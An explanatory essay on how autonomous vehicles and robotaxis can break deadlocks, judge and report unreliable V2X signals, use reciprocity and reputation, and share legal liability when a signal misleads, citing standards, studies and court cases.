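Random waiting times work in much the same way. Suppose each car picks a wait between 0 and 5 seconds, and a car needs half a second to notice that the other has started. Both cars then start, and clash, in 19% of attempts, and the first car moves after an average of 1.7 seconds. With waits of up to 10 seconds, they clash in about 10% of attempts, but the first car takes twice as long to move, an average of 3.3 seconds. A good compromise is to begin with the shorter range and double it after each clash, as computers sharing a network cable do. Fewer than 2% of encounters then have two clashes in a row.

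The cars have to set off at walking pace. A 19% chance of meeting the other car head-on would be intolerable at normal speed, but it is below the 23% limit calculated earlier for a car that can easily stop and back up. The cars also have to choose their random waiting times independently, because two copies of a program that use the same random numbers will choose the same wait.

People resolve such deadlocks less formally. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) observes that one or more drivers usually test whether they can go first, and presents an algorithm that imitates this. A robotaxi that moves forward a little after a random wait would probably make sense to a human driver, but one that stays still while it counts down looks stuck.

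Random waiting is easy to exploit, though. A company could program its cars to pick a wait of zero every time, and they would nearly always go first against cars that pick at random. If every company did this, the deadlock would return. Vehicles with radios could use the "odd" or "even" draw described earlier to avoid this problem.

*A-DRIVE* (2022), a protocol for connected vehicles, uses random numbers only when the vehicles are still waiting outside the junction. If vehicles are blocking each other inside it, the one for which yielding is harder goes first. If two are face to face, the one closer to a passing space backs up, and the protocol takes account of any vehicles queuing behind. These rules suit a jam like the one in Austin much better than a coin toss, which could require a car to reverse when another is right behind it.

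### What to remember about a sender

After an encounter, a vehicle can use what happened to judge the same sender's next signal. The table continues the illustrative example, in which 5% of senders are unreliable and fail half the time.

| Known about the sender | Chance it is unreliable | Chance its next signal fails | Chance of failure once it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 4.4% | 0.23% |
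| It has broken one signal | 57% | 29% | 2.0% |
| It has broken two signals in a row | 97% | 49% | 4.6% |

A single failure should greatly lower the receiver's confidence in the sender, because unreliable senders fail 25 times as often as reliable ones. There is still a 43% chance that the sender is reliable and was unlucky, so the receiver should be cautious but not punish it. The receiver should wait for that sender to stop completely instead of treating braking as enough evidence that it will yield.

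Trust returns quickly in this model. Five kept signals in a row bring the chance that the sender is unreliable back below 5%. A sender that understood this could keep five signals and then break the sixth when doing so would save it a lot of time. This strategy violates the model's assumption that each sender has a fixed failure rate.

Designers of reputation schemes have to allow for such behaviour. ETSI describes an example in which every sender starts with a trust score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rises and falls in steps whose sizes are set separately. If the steps were equal, a sender that told the truth only two-thirds of the time would still tend to gain trust. Each step down has to be at least 19 times as large as a step up if senders that fail more than 5% of the time are to lose trust on average.

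Tian, Gao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Evaluating Reputation Management Schemes of Internet of Vehicles* that tests of these schemes should include attackers who change their strategy. In their simulations, attack strategies evolve over time, and they measure how well a scheme protects the system by the state the system finally reaches. This is a more demanding test than one against attackers who never adapt.

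These calculations don't help if the receiver cannot recognise the sender, as happens when a vehicle changes its identity number for privacy. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) shows that privacy and reputation can also depend on each other. A vehicle is harder to follow if many others change identity in the same place at the same time, but changing has drawbacks, so some may not bother. Several schemes therefore give a better reputation to vehicles that join in. For a vehicle to keep that reputation after changing identity, a trusted body must be able to connect its old number with the new one.

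Keeping records on fleets instead of individual cars avoids much of this difficulty. Anyone can see that a car is a Waymo or a Zoox, and a record of its fleet's behavior does not reveal where any one passenger went. Fleet records are also more useful, because cars running the same software tend to fail in the same ways. About 500 observed signals are usually enough to tell a fleet that breaks 4% of its signals from one that breaks 2%. A large fleet could produce that many in a day, but a single car might take months.

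A software update can make the old record misleading, so the count should give more weight to signals sent since the latest update. This approach suits robotaxis better than private cars, because a driver's choice of brand is weak evidence of whether they will do what they signal.

### Whether to retaliate

A vehicle that remembers failures can punish them. The simplest way is to treat others as they treated you, which game theorists call direct reciprocity. Suppose that whenever two cars meet, each can give up 3 seconds to save the other 5. One of them plays tit for tat, helping at the first meeting and then copying what the other did last time.

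A partner that always helps gains 5 seconds and gives up 3 at each meeting, a net gain of 2, while one that never helps gains 5 seconds once and nothing afterwards. If *w* is the chance of another meeting after each one, always helping gains an average of 2 / (1 − *w*) seconds in total, which is more than 5 only if *w* is above 60%.

*Self-Organization Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation with Cultural Propagation* (2013), which grew out of models of driver behaviour, ties direct reciprocity to the chance of meeting the same partner again. Two neighbours who share a narrow lane may meet often enough for reciprocity to work, but most drivers in a city do not. Two large fleets in one city, however, will almost certainly meet again, so reciprocity could work between the companies that run them.

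However, accidental failures make tit for tat fragile. If both sides use it and each accidentally fails to help 2% of the time, the first failure comes after about 25 meetings on average. The two sides then take turns retaliating for each other's last refusal. After about 50 more meetings on average, another accident leaves both refusing to help, and neither has a reason to start again.

Limited forgiveness solves this. Suppose a company overlooks 30% of failures and helps anyway. Cycles of retaliation would soon end, and a rival that never helped would gain an average of 1.5 seconds per meeting, less than the 2 seconds it would gain by cooperating. At 40%, the two gains would be equal and the deterrent would disappear.

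Vehicles that rarely meet the same partner could rely on reputation, helping only those known to have helped others, but the evidence for this is discouraging. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation mechanism was not enough to make learning agents cooperate, although it could work when combined with a built-in reward. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) also describes reputation alone as a weak cause of cooperation.

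Simple reputation scores also fall whenever somebody refuses to help, even if the refusal was a justified response to a cheat. A scheme that exempts justified refusals works better in theory, but it requires other vehicles to know what the cheat did earlier.

On the road, the form of retaliation matters more than its effectiveness. A car that punishes another by refusing to yield at a junction risks the collision that yielding is meant to prevent, and endangers passengers who are not responsible for the software. Even a delay that endangers no one, like the blocked bridge described earlier, would hold up other people too. A robotaxi should retaliate only by withholding favours it does not owe, such as braking to let another company's car change lanes.

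Even refusing a rival fleet's requests in retaliation could cause trouble. Monteuuis and colleagues count refusing every request as an attack, because it slows traffic, and suggest checking for vehicles that keep declining requests or decline those from a particular sender. A fleet that retaliated against one rival in this way would closely match that description. Companies that want to use reciprocity would have to agree in advance which refusals are legitimate.

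### Reporting and exclusion

A vehicle can report a suspicious message to an authority instead of retaliating. Because the authority can collect reports from many vehicles, it can more easily distinguish a persistent fault from an isolated error. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024), known as J3287, specifies a report format for the United States and outlines the system around it. ETSI has a similar specification for Europe.

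Under ETSI's scheme, a vehicle checks incoming messages against its sensor data, its map and other messages. It might detect that a sender's stated position is inside a building or does not match its own radar readings. The report it sends to the authority must include the original signed message, so that the authority can check the evidence and confirm who sent it. The vehicle encrypts the report and signs it with a temporary identity.

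The authority can respond by having the sender's certificate revoked. Other vehicles then stop trusting the sender's messages, and a separate list can stop it from obtaining new certificates. To protect privacy, the authority must not be able to connect a vehicle's temporary and permanent identities from the report alone. Investigators may have to ask another part of the system to make that connection.

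None of this happens in real time. A vehicle may upload its report hours later over a home Wi-Fi connection, and it does not wait for a decision. A vehicle facing a false signal therefore has to protect itself, although reporting the signal can protect the next vehicle that meets the sender.

Monteuuis and colleagues identified 16 kinds of attack on J3186, including invented vehicles, false values and refusals to cooperate. They rated eight as high risk, one as medium and seven as low. Most of the attacks need no special equipment, but many are easy to trace because the attacker has to sign the messages. The ratings are only a rough guide. The researchers rated the impact of refusing all requests as high because it makes traffic less efficient, although a traffic jam is medium on their own scale.

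More importantly, they found that the standards contained checks for position reports and hazard warnings but none for manoeuvre messages. The January 2026 version of ETSI's specification has dedicated report formats for European position reports and hazard warnings and for the American safety message, but still has none for manoeuvre messages. It would therefore be hard to report, in a standard way, a vehicle that signals it will leave a gap and then closes it. The evidence would also have to cover more than one message, because a commitment looks normal until the sender breaks it.

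Withdrawing a vehicle's certificate is a severe penalty for an occasional broken promise. The vehicle can still drive, but others will ignore its hazard warnings as well as its requests. The threshold should be a failure rate rather than a number of failures, because a reliable car that sends ten signals a day and fails 2% of the time will still break two promises every ten days. A temporary ban on requesting manoeuvres would be a better response to repeated broken promises. Certificates should be withdrawn only from senders whose messages are dangerous or persistently false.

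For robotaxis, regulators can also act on the operator's permit. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), police have been able to issue notices to manufacturers since 1 July when they see an alleged traffic violation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem. The penalty falls on the company that controls the software, but only for traffic violations, and a car that edges forward as a bluff and then stops may not have committed one.

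### Who pays when a signal misleads

If a misleading signal leads to a crash, a court may have to decide how much the sender is to blame. The available cases concern human drivers and railways and do not follow a single rule.

British courts have divided blame differently in similar cases where a driver pulled out of a side road because an approaching vehicle was signalling a turn. In *Wadsworth v Gillespie*, described on Road Traffic Accident Law, a motorcyclist with a misleading indicator was one-third at fault and the driver who relied on it was two-thirds at fault. In *Davis v Swinwood*, from the same source, the driver who pulled out was entirely at fault, even though the approaching lorry was indicating, moving slowly and positioned as if to turn. In a third case, *Winter v Cotton*, described on the British legal advice site Bike Lawyer, the driver who signalled and slowed down was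 entirely responsible.

Slowing down makes a signal much more believable in the calculation above, but these outcomes show that it does not reliably shift the blame. If a robotaxi pulls out because another car is indicating and braking, and the two collide, the robotaxi's operator could still have to pay for all the damage.

American courts disagree about whether drivers who wave others through are liable for resulting crashes. In *Gilmer v. Ellington* (2008), a California Courts of Appeal case, a turning driver hit a motorcyclist after another motorist gestured to the driver to go. The trial court found that the motorist who gestured owed the motorcyclist no duty. Courts in Georgia, Michigan and Ohio have also rejected such claims. A New York decision summarised by New York Appellate Digest (2014) allows them if the driver who was waved through relied on the gesture as a sign that the path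 was clear, which a jury usually decides.

In *Key v. Hamilton* (2012), as reported by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a truck driver named Key stood on his doorsill, checked the traffic behind him and waved another driver, Owens, across. Owens could not see past the truck and hit Hamilton, who was coming along the next lane. The jury assigned 50% of the fault to Owens, 45% to Key and 5% to Hamilton, and the appeal court upheld a judgment of $990,000. The court held that an ordinary courtesy wave never creates a duty, but that Key had one because he had checked the road and signalled that it was clear. One judge dissented, arguing that a driver cannot hand the duty to look to someone else.

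The same distinction applies to the two kinds of display discussed earlier. "Braking" shows a pedestrian only what the car is doing, much like a courtesy wave. "Walk" is closer to Key's signal because a pedestrian may reasonably take it to mean that the next lane is safe too, especially when the car's sensors cover the whole street.

A 1947 case in the Supreme Court of California suggests that operators could also be liable for how they design a display. In *Startup v. Pacific Electric Ry. Co*, a train hit a car at a crossing with an automatic warning signal. The car's occupants said the signal had stopped after one train passed, although another was close behind on the same track. The railway argued that the signal would have worked if staff had followed its rules, which required trains to stay at least 2,500 feet apart.

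The court held that a company that installs such a signal must take reasonable care that it does not become a trap for people who rely on it. A jury could find the design negligent because it depended on staff following a rule. The court did not decide that the railway was at fault, and it said that drivers must still take some care. But a robotaxi company would face a similar argument if it used a display to tell people to cross and the display was safe only as long as every other car behaved as expected.
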